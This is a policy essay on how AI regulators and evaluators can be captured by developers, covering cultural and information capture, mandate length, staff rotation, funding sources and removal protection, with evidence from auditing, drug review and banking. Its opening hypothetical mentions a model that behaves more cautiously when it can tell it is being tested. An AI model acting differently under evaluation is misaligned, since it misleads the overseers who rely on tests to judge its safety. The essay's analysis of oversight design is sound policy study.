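Suppose an evaluator at a government institute was trained as a machine-learning researcher and still thinks of herself as one. She finds that a model behaves more cautiously when it can tell it is being tested. The developer's chief scientist, whose papers she admires, says the result is a quirk of the test. A critic she has never met calls it a serious warning. The data fit both explanations. She accepts the chief scientist's, puts the result in a footnote and believes she has been fair. Nobody has offered her anything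 or lied to her. One such decision might do little harm, but if she settles every close call the same way, her errors will all favour the developer.

Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he writes that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. The evaluator, for example, might have been optimistic about AI long before she read the chief scientist's papers.

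The evidence for AI is mixed. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak believes they did with finance. But several thought officials deferred to executives' technical reputation and social standing, and one noted that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they may assess.

### Information capture

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described a different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An American agency that proposes a rule usually has to invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. Nothing forces commenters to be brief, so a company can send more material than the agency can assess, and groups with less money can't keep up. The company then gains control over the decision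 because few others can follow the argument.

Suppose an AI agency with four specialists proposes a rule on reporting safety incidents. Developers respond with 6,000 pages of genuine logs, studies and legal objections, and every page may be accurate. If the specialists have 60 working days, each must read 25 pages a day and check the analysis behind them. Two public-interest groups can't analyse the logs, so they send three pages each. The agency fears that a court will fault it for missing a technical objection, so it narrows the rule to incidents that nobody disputes.

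Language models make such submissions much easier to write. They can also help an agency read the submissions, if it is willing to rely on a model from one of the companies concerned.

Wei and colleagues use "information capture" more broadly, to include agenda-setting and withholding information as well as overload. Only one of their experts mentioned overload, citing the many industry comments on a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Complaints about AI companies have so far more often been about withholding information. An overseer may face both problems at once if a developer provides thousands of pages on the points it wants to discuss and almost nothing on a test that went badly.

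### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a stated public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and evidence that industry intended the shift and helped cause it.

The two studies supply only part of this proof. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed proposed 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, was the only goal most of them named. Both studies describe what companies do and want, but neither compares the resulting policy with what officials would have adopted without the companies' influence.

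The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better candidate because it went through successive drafts. The code is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, and industry took part in the drafting. Birhane and colleagues, citing a commentary by three critics, say that each stage diluted the code until its protections for human rights became optional. The act's stated aims define the public interest here, and they include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. If the critics are right, the code moved away from one of those aims in a way that saved developers work. Capture is plausible but unproven, because it is unclear whether developers caused the change. National governments may have wanted a lighter code for their own reasons, or the drafters may have thought the earlier versions went beyond the act.

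The case of the evaluator who trusted the chief scientist would probably fail the test for capture, because the developer did not try to influence her through his reputation. The result would be different if the developer had chosen him for the meeting because it knew she admired him. Intent is essential to an accusation of capture, but it matters less to someone designing an oversight body. A second reviewer who doesn't know which scientist gave which explanation would help whether or not the influence was intended.

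### Too little regulation, or too much?

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean opposite things. Some say companies get weak rules or none, while others say the leading companies want strict rules to shut out smaller rivals and open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The best evidence for the first charge is the record of attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One of their experts said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A developer can therefore appear responsible while an association it helps to fund opposes a bill.

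Governments have their own reasons to go easy on AI companies, including economic growth and competition with China. If ministers would have weakened a rule anyway, lobbying made no difference. Lobbying also sometimes fails. Industry opposed regulating general-purpose models under the AI Act, but the final law regulates them.

The second charge follows Stigler's theory that established companies use the state to control entry to their markets. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a less dramatic explanation of why a large company might support regulation. If the law requires what the company already does, the company pays little extra, while its competitors have to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rushing to regulate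 AI may expose the public to capture, because lawmakers have to rely on the dominant companies for expertise.

Only three of the 17 experts discussed the use of AI rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no reason to seek protection from competition because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That was a fair point in early 2024, but the revenue in Anthropic's filings shows it is out of date. The other said that legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about companies that want to build a frontier model from scratch, but a start-up that adapts an open model avoids most of that cost, so a legal barrier could matter to it.

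*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules against competition in recent decades. The concession is more convincing because it weakens a popular argument for the paper's own position. The paper sees a greater risk from other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, which might press a regulator to protect them from AI. The design of some proposals also counts against the claim that large AI companies want regulation in order to limit competition. A licensing rule that covers only the largest developers, as the verification duty in the FRONTIER Act would, puts most of its burden on the companies accused of wanting it.

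Capture is hardest to identify in rules that affect open models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't take back the copies or monitor how people use them. A rule that required either would effectively ban open release, and companies that sell access through their own servers would profit because they could comply. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, being unable to recall it would be a serious safety problem. The companies' profit is therefore not enough to show that the rule is a product of capture. Critics would have to show that the danger is too small to justify the restriction, or that a less restrictive rule would control it equally well.

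The first charge currently has better support because it rests on specific attempts to weaken specific rules, whereas the second relies mainly on motive and a few public statements. Both could be true of the same company, which might support licences in general and then lobby against every condition that would slow its own releases.

### When "capture" is itself a lobbying argument

Opponents of regulation can use the second charge to argue that governments should not regulate AI at all, since the largest companies would end up controlling the rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make this accusation. Their examples include a 2023 submission to a House of Lords committee by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced the same year that it would support political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". They also cite research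 by Adler (2021) on a use of the tactic that predates the AI debate, in Boston, where claims of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire industry.

An accuser's financial interest doesn't make the accusation false. But the argument assumes what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. If capture is weak, the sensible response is to keep the rule and reduce industry's influence. An opponent of an AI law would need to show that strong capture is likely, and the fact that large companies helped draft the law doesn't show this.

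Critics of the industry make the reverse accusation, that companies use the language of safety to resist oversight. *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes this accusation in its title. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies the evidence that people submit to regulators in public comments, cites the paper. A company that publishes a voluntary safety policy may be trying to reduce risk, to make a binding law seem unnecessary, or both. How it responds when a legislature proposes to make the same policy compulsory would be better evidence of its motives than the policy itself.

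### Evidence that would separate influence from capture

A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of capture. The table lists some evidence that would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | Suggests legitimate influence | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts of a rule | Changes follow arguments that independent experts can confirm | Changes follow company requests even where independent tests contradict them |
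| A company's internal documents | Staff believed what they told the regulator | Staff knew about a risk and deliberately left it out |
| The same argument from different people | Officials treat it alike whoever makes it | It succeeds only when a company makes it |
| Close decisions over several years | Errors fall on both sides | Errors repeatedly favour the industry |

Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a leak. Drafts and meeting records are easier to obtain, and a legislature could require agencies to publish them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to restrain industry, but such rules would still let researchers check whether a draft changed shortly after a meeting with a developer and whether anyone else had asked for the change.

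An agency could test for cultural capture by giving two groups of reviewers the same test results and the same explanation of a worrying finding, but telling one group that the explanation came from a famous developer and the other that it came from an unknown company. If 60% of the first group cleared the model and only 40% of the second did, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the developer's name would account for the difference. The agency should then hide company names from its reviewers wherever it can, though the result would not show that the developer intended to exploit its reputation.

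## Does a longer mandate protect against capture?

A longer mandate reduces the risk of capture in some ways and increases it in others. An overseer with many years left in a good job has more to lose from misconduct and more time to learn how a developer works. But the developer also has more time to win the overseer's trust, and the two can trade favours that strangers would not risk.

Campante, Chor and Do (2008), in *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, studied a similar tension among national leaders. A leader who expects to lose power soon steals what he can before he leaves, but companies pay larger bribes to a leader who will stay long enough to deliver his side of the deal. When they compared countries, perceived corruption was highest where leaders typically served for very short or very long periods, and lower in between. Perceptions are a rough measure of corruption,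 and an AI evaluator has no public budget to steal from, so the exact pattern may not carry over. The point about bribes does carry over, because a developer gains more from bribing an overseer who will handle its next five models than one who is about to leave.

### What an overseer has to lose

The length of the mandate enters the bribery condition through R, the value of keeping the job. Let w be the job's yearly premium, meaning how much better it is than the overseer's next-best option, and let n be the number of years left. Then R = wn. With p as the chance of detection and S as the sanction, the smallest bribe worth taking is

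p(wn + S).

The table keeps the earlier assumptions of a 10% chance of detection and a $2 million sanction.

| Years left | Premium of $50,000 a year | Premium of $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $205,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| 10 | $250,000 | $700,000 |

An official with ten years left in the less attractive job is no harder to bribe than one with a year left in the attractive job. A long mandate therefore helps only if the post is worth keeping. This is a problem for AI oversight, because a machine-learning specialist in a public agency could often earn more at a developer. If she stays only until a better offer arrives, her premium is close to zero and a longer term adds almost no deterrence. If she values the work enough to accept the lower pay, that value counts towards the premium too. But even the highest figure in the table is a tiny fraction of the $227 million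 that the developer in the earlier example could afford.

The table also shows why the last year in office is a weak point. The well-paid overseer's threshold falls from $700,000 at the start to $250,000 at the end, only because less time is left in the job. A forfeitable pension can offset part of this drop. Campante and colleagues cite Ferraz and Finan's research on audits of Brazilian municipalities, which found that mayors in their final permitted term were more corrupt than mayors in their first. First-term mayors can also seek re-election, unlike appointed regulators, so the comparison is only a loose one.

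The effect of a longer mandate depends on how long overseers expect to stay, which may be much less than the law allows. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) analysed the careers of 684 commissioners at eleven American regulatory commissions. Members other than the chair served for an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s, but 3.9 years in the 2010s. Officials appointed for ten years may still behave as if they had a four-year term.

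### How time builds trust

A corrupt deal works only if each side believes that the other will keep its word. Suppose a developer promises to pay an overseer b after each favourable decision, and each decision is worth g to the developer. Let q be the chance that the same overseer will also handle its next case. If the developer breaks its promise, it saves b today but the overseer never helps it again. It then loses a gain of g − b in every future case they would have shared, which adds up to (g − b)q/(1 − q). Keeping the promise is worthwhile if b is smaller than that sum, which simplifies to

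b < qg.

If a favour is worth $1 million and the chance of meeting again is 90%, the overseer can trust a promise of up to $900,000. If rotation cuts that chance to 10%, he can trust a promise of only $100,000, which is less than the $250,000 he would need in the earlier example, so the deal fails. But even at 10%, a lenient decision worth $277 million would support a promise of almost $28 million. Rotation can therefore stop a steady trade in modest favours, but it does much less to prevent a single very valuable one.

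Jean Tirole argued in 1986 that we should expect collusion to grow over the course of a relationship. As Leaver (2007) summarises his argument in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, trust lets the parties raise the stakes, and each can use past collusion to blackmail the other into continuing.

In theory, a known end date should prevent this cooperation if both sides reason backward from it. The developer has no reason to pay after the last decision, so the overseer has no reason to help with it, which removes the reward for cooperating on the decision before, and so on back to the start. The laboratory experiments on bribery show that people don't usually reason this way. The formula also leaves out cultural capture, which needs no promises and can grow over years of working with the same engineers.

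### Length, renewal, staggering and rotation

Debates about mandates often run together four separate choices:

- **Length** is the number of years in a term.
- **Renewability** determines whether the same person can serve another term.
- **Staggering** means that the members of a board finish their terms in different years.
- **Rotation** moves an individual inspector from one company to another, while the inspector keeps the job.

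A legislature could give a regulator's board members ten-year terms and still require its inspectors to change companies every two years.

Staggered terms mainly protect a board from whoever appoints it. Suppose a board has five members with ten-year terms. If all the terms end together, the government in office picks all five replacements, and a developer with influence over that government needs to use it only once. If one term ends every two years, a government that lasts four years fills two seats. Some members will also always remember the last dispute with a developer. But staggering slows the repair of a captured board just as much. Early resignations can also defeat the scheme, because if members leave after four years of a ten-year term, one government can fill most of the seats.

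A renewable term gives whoever decides on reappointment leverage over the regulator. If a regulator finishes a critical report on a developer three months before a minister decides whether to reappoint her, she can see that a milder report would be safer, even if the minister never threatens her. If the law allows only one term, the minister has no second term to offer or withhold. The term should also be long, because a regulator on a single two-year term would start looking for her next job almost immediately.

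A long, non-renewable term makes a regulator less accountable. A regulator may turn out to be slow, out of date or too friendly with developers without doing anything that would justify dismissal, and the public must then wait for the term to end. The government also can't reward good work with reappointment. Carrigan and Poole (2015) find that independence gives a regulator stability and deeper expertise, but warn that it can reduce accountability and may itself increase the risk of capture. One reason is that developers have more to gain from influencing an appointment when the term is long, since getting a sympathetic candidate appointed once could benefit them for ten years.

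The European Court of Human Rights provides some evidence on renewal. Each member state has one judge on the court, who sits even in cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could stand for re-election, so a judge who wanted to stay had a reason to please her own government. A reform then replaced these with a single nine-year term. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges' opinions criticised the appointing state more often after the change. Because the reform both lengthened terms and ended renewal, the two effects are hard to separate.

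*Shaping the Bench*, a study of the EU's Court of Justice, where governments can reappoint judges, concludes that renewable terms threaten independence less than people commonly believe. It finds that governments did decline to reappoint some judges because of their ideology, even though the judges vote in secret. But governments also wanted judges who had influence within the court, and they reappointed most of those who were eligible. This result depends on governments learning from a judge's colleagues who does good work. AI evaluators do much of their work under confidentiality agreements, so a minister deciding on a reappointment would have less information besides complaints from developers.

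A single term also needs a firm end, because if a government can keep an overseer in her post by delaying the choice of a successor, her term is close to renewable. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights stay in office until a replacement arrives. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly backed a proposal to limit such extensions to one year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Bid to improve ECtHR judge-selection process* (2026).

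### Longer terms at American utility commissions

Leaver's study is the most direct evidence on the length of regulators' terms. American state commissions control electricity companies' prices. When a company's costs fall, its commission can open a review, which may force the company to cut its prices. If long terms make capture easier, commissioners with longer terms should open fewer reviews.

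Leaver proposed a different explanation for lenient regulation, in which commissioners are honest but worry about their reputations. A company will complain loudly if a commissioner is wrongly tough, but if she is wrongly generous, it keeps quiet and few others notice. A less able commissioner can therefore hide her mistakes by being generous. Her reputation matters more to her if she will soon need another job, so on this account shorter terms should produce more leniency.

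Leaver tested the two explanations on 99 electricity companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points where costs had fallen most. Each extra year of term was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household.

Five of the states changed their terms during the period, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in those states, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept their long terms. This comparison is statistically weak because so few states changed their terms, but it is consistent with the study's other results.

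The results count against the simple claim that longer terms lead to capture. They don't establish that fear of criticism explains them, since commissioners with longer terms may have had more experience. The records often didn't show whether the company or the commission had asked for the review, although the lower bills suggest that the extra reviews were not mainly requests for higher prices. Most terms were four to eight years, and Leaver warns against reading the results as a case for "jobs for life".

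Leaver's account fits AI oversight quite well. A developer knows its own model better than anyone, so it can quickly expose an evaluator who has misread a test and delayed a launch. If the evaluator wrongly clears a model, the developer has no reason to mention it. The comparison no longer holds if the model then causes a serious accident, which would damage the evaluator's reputation far more than a slightly high electricity bill would damage a commissioner's.

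### Rotation in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in the parts of its administration most exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the policy in a laboratory. The study appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, but the figures here come from the 1999 version.

The participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds as either a firm or an official. In each round:

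1. The firm could offer the official a bribe of one to nine talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm two talers, and the official received three times the amount offered.
2. The official accepted or refused. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings from the game and drop out.
3. The official made a decision. The honest option gave both players 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

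The dishonest option gave the firm an extra 20 talers but cost everyone else 48 in total. Players who cared only about money should never have bribed, because the official already had the bribe when she decided, and the honest option paid her more.

In Abbink's control group, 18 firms each dealt with the same official throughout. In the rotation group of 54 people, a computer paired firms and officials at random in every round. Rotation cut the average offer by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers. The share of rounds that ended in the harmful decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials in the rotation group more often took the money and then decided honestly, but they did not refuse bribes noticeably more often.

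Later experiments broadly support the effect on officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms anticipated this and bribed less. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

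Abbink acknowledges that the officials in his experiment needed no expertise, so rotating them had no downside. They also changed partners after every decision, which is closer to assigning a new reviewer to each AI model than to moving an inspector after five years.

### Rotation in auditing

Accounting is a field where the overseer does need expertise. The United States requires the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to hand over after at most five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The EU requires companies to change both partner and firm, as Pettinicchio (2020) explains in *Empirical evidence*. A new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but has to learn the client's business from scratch.

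*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), the largest study of American partner changes, found that they had very little effect on audit quality. It used confidential data from the American audit regulator, covering more than 3,300 companies and 3,852 partner changes between 2008 and 2014. Its measures of quality included later corrections to the accounts and faults found by inspectors. On average, quality did not decline as partners approached the end of their five years, and a new partner brought little improvement. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections in the first two years after a change.

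These results don't show that unlimited terms would be harmless. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. Audit firms also worked to smooth the handovers. New partners spent extra hours in their first year, and for large, complex clients the successor seems to have shadowed the outgoing partner before taking over.

A smaller study by Kuang and colleagues examined 171 compulsory changes of audit partner between 2003 and 2019. According to CFO Dive, it found no loss of quality as partners stayed longer, but some evidence that serious errors were more likely in the first year or years after a change.

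Replacing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. Gipper and colleagues found that after a change of firm, audits took many more hours and inspectors were more likely to find faults. But new firms were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, which suggests that a fresh look had some value. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang found that long relationships harmed audit quality and that a fresh look helped only within the first ten years.

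Italy required listed companies to change audit firms long before the rest of the EU did. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. New firms offered a discount at first, but later charged more than enough to recover it. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

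Another Italian study suggests that renewal may be part of the explanation. Italian audit firms served three-year terms, which the client could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) predicted lower quality in the first two terms, when the auditor still hoped for reappointment. Quality was indeed highest in the last term, according to Bocconi University.

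An auditor also knows the client best in the last term, so experience could produce the same result. But experience alone should bring steady improvement, whereas losing the chance of reappointment should bring a jump after the sixth year. The contrast with Brazil's mayors is still useful, because the mayors had been trying to please voters, and losing the chance of re-election weakened their discipline. The auditors had been trying to please the company they were checking, so losing the chance of reappointment freed them. An audit firm in its last term also still had a reputation to protect with other clients. A final term is therefore most dangerous when an overseer had behaved well in order to keep the job, and safest when the overseer had depended on the company's approval.

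A review by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, found the evidence on changing audit firms inconclusive, with some signs that rotation makes auditors look more independent but little proof that they actually become so. A 2003 US government study, which Lennox quotes in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, concluded that mandatory rotation may not be the most efficient way to improve independence and quality, given the cost and the knowledge lost when auditors change.

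### Mandates for AI overseers

Losing an evaluator's accumulated knowledge probably does more harm in AI than in accounting. Accounts follow common standards, while each frontier developer has its own tools, training methods and safeguards. If an evaluator needs six months to understand them, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year mandate but only a tenth of a five-year one. Mistakes made through inexperience may also be harder to reverse, since accounting errors can often be corrected in later accounts, but wrongly clearing an AI model may be permanent if the developer then publishes the model's parameters.

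Testing methods change within months, which weakens the usual case for long service. An evaluator who was an expert on appointment can fall behind well before a ten-year term ends. But her knowledge of a particular developer, such as which records it keeps and which questions its staff avoid, loses value more slowly. Giving her time for research would keep her technical skills current without the need to replace her. Moving her between developers could also help by showing her several approaches to the same problem, but each company would worry that she was carrying its secrets to a rival.

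The shortage of qualified people limits what rotation can do. Suppose that only three outside teams can evaluate frontier models, and that they rotate among three developers every two years. Each team returns to its first developer after only four years away, so they already know each other, and the other developers may hear about a team that angers one of them. Abbink also divided his participants into groups of three firms and three officials, but he didn't tell them about the groups, so they had no reason to expect the same partner again soon, whereas AI evaluators would know which developer they would work with next.

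The audit evidence supports rotating people rather than whole organisations. A regulator or evaluation body could stay with a developer for many years, keeping its records and tools, but change the lead evaluator every three or four years. The new lead could work alongside the outgoing one for the last few months, as audit partners appear to do with large clients. For each major model, the body could also add a reviewer chosen at random from its other staff, so that the developer wouldn't know in advance whom to cultivate. This is the nearest practical equivalent to Abbink's random pairing.

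A single staggered term of six to eight years seems reasonable for the head or board of a public regulator. It is long enough to outlast most governments and make learning worthwhile, and close to the range in which Leaver found that longer terms helped. No study has tested such terms in AI oversight, so the exact length is a judgement. Lawmakers who worry that the technology will change completely in that time could review the regulator's powers and testing rules every year or two, while leaving its members in office.

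## How do funding and job security affect a public regulator?

A public regulator depends on whoever can cut its budget or dismiss its head. That may be a legislature, a minister or the industry, and protection from one often leaves the regulator more exposed to another. A regulator funded by company fees, for example, is less vulnerable to a hostile parliament but more vulnerable to pressure from the companies.

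### Four sources of money

A legislature can fund a regulator by voting its budget every year (an appropriation), letting it charge a fee for each case, or imposing a levy that every company in the industry must pay, whether or not it has a case pending. It can also provide several years' money in advance through a long grant or an endowment.

| Source | Who can punish the regulator by withholding it | Main weakness |
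|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Legislature and government, every year | Companies can lobby for a cut |
| Fee per case | Any company that can take its cases elsewhere | The regulator has a reason to keep its customers |
| Levy on the industry | Whoever sets the rate | Large payers expect a say in how the regulator works |
| Endowment or multi-year grant | Nobody until the money runs out, then whoever renews it | Costs may outgrow the fund |

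Suppose an AI regulator needs $100 million a year and oversees five developers of equal size. If it is funded by fees and developers can switch to another regulator, it loses $20 million each time one leaves. Under a compulsory levy, each developer owes $20 million whatever the regulator decides, and can avoid paying only by leaving the market or persuading the legislature to change the levy. If the legislature funds the regulator through an appropriation, developers pay nothing, but a few hostile legislators can threaten the whole $100 million.

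The industry could easily afford a levy. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic alone would pay about $68 million a year if the levy were 0.1% of revenue. An endowment would be harder to arrange. With a 4% annual payout, the regulator in the example would need $2.5 billion at the start, and the cost of testing AI models could well grow faster than the fund.

### Drug reviews and their deadlines

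The best-studied case of industry funding is the American system of user fees for new medicines. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency accepted a target of finishing 90% of standard reviews within twelve months, and later within ten.

A company now pays the FDA over $4 million to review a full drug application and doesn't get this back if the drug is rejected, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. The industry has leverage every five years, when the fee law is due to expire and FDA officials negotiate new performance goals with industry representatives before Congress renews it. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, so it would struggle if Congress let them lapse.

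The fees sped up drug approvals. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also reported that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is too small to show that fees made approvals less safe.

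*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

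FDA staff replied in the same journal that the association was no longer statistically significant once they had corrected errors in the data. Carpenter's team revised its data and stood by its conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Reviewers may have rushed these approvals, or the drugs still waiting near the deadline may more often have been difficult ones, which take longest to review.

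If haste caused the harm, it came from the deadline that industry obtained in exchange for its money, and a deadline can do the same harm when taxpayers fund the regulator. AI developers are racing each other and will want short, fixed reviews. If a model may launch unless the regulator objects by day 30, a developer gains by waiting until day 25 to supply its records. A rule that pauses the review period until the records arrive would remove that advantage.

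### Banks that could choose their supervisor

An American drug company that wants to sell in the United States has to deal with the FDA, but American banks have had more choice of regulator. A bank can hold a state or federal charter, which helps determine who supervises it and who it pays fees to.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) compares state and federal bank supervisors. The comparison is unusually clean because many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a timetable they don't control, and both examiners apply the same rules and rating scale. State agencies depend largely on fees from the banks they supervise, while the federal agencies in the study did not charge these banks for examinations.

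Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, and banks there were slower to repay government assistance. Agarwal and his colleagues attributed the leniency partly to the states' greater concern for their local economies and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the revolving door as a cause, and the study doesn't show that fees caused the leniency.

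Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tested the effect of fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014). Supervisors publish schedules that set each bank's fee by its size, and Kisin and Manela used these schedules to separate the effect of a higher fee from other differences between banks. They concluded that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees, and that those banks took more risk as a result.

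The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that oversaw savings banks, received between 12% and 15% of its income in fees from Washington Mutual, the largest bank it supervised, according to a 2011 report by a US Senate investigations subcommittee. The agency's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but their superiors did little to make the bank correct them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the agency's supervision. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

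The evidence against fee funding is stronger in banking than in medicines, probably because a bank could leave its regulator. A frontier developer would have the same leverage if it could choose between several approved regulators or move its legal home to a state with a more lenient one. A single national regulator with a compulsory levy would avoid this problem, although a developer could still threaten to launch its models abroad first.

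### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees the brokerages that fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

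Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

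He expects the money to come mostly from industry because the body would need to hire leading specialists and pay for large amounts of computing power. He doesn't explain who would set each company's contribution or what would happen if one refused to pay. These details determine whether the payments would work like a levy that companies must pay or a donation they can stop.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The White House was soon reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

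The blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* makes three objections to Hassabis's proposal. The developers would pay the body that examines them. They would also help design the early tests, since the body would not write its own until it had the technical capacity. And they would influence the threshold for which models need a review, which they could use to burden smaller rivals.

FINRA's record gives some support to the objection about money. According to the same post, $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024 was regulatory revenue from member firms. The post also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found that it had punished only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities. Six years without a case in the central business of investment banking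 suggests that FINRA did not look very hard, although a low count could also mean that few bankers broke the rules or that the SEC handled the serious cases.

An AI regulator could depend on the firms that fund it even more than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and although the large ones pay far more than the small ones, most could leave with little effect on its budget. If five developers split the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its income. They also have more interests in common than 3,000 brokerages do, so they could agree more easily on what to demand in return.

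Hassabis's text contains partial answers. The board would have independent members, and the body would eventually develop its own tests and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the frontier would be exempt, and the body would keep updating the threshold. The delay in introducing independent tests is the weakest part of the plan, because the first tests would set what developers and officials regard as a normal review.

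The blog post recommends public money instead, which would shift direct control of the budget from the developers to the government. The American testing centre shows how little money a government may provide. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law, collected and passed on by the treasury, would answer most of the objection about payment and still raise the sums Hassabis wants.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The choice between a private body and an agency may matter less than it appears. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could block an AI model's release would probably need a similar government review. A developer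 that lost its case before the private body would then try to influence the officials reviewing the decision, and politicians who could dismiss those officials might do the same.

### Protection from dismissal

Removal protection limits the reasons for which a government can dismiss an official. American laws that provide it often allow dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under such a rule, a president can dismiss a regulator for taking bribes or never coming to work, but not for reaching conclusions the president dislikes.

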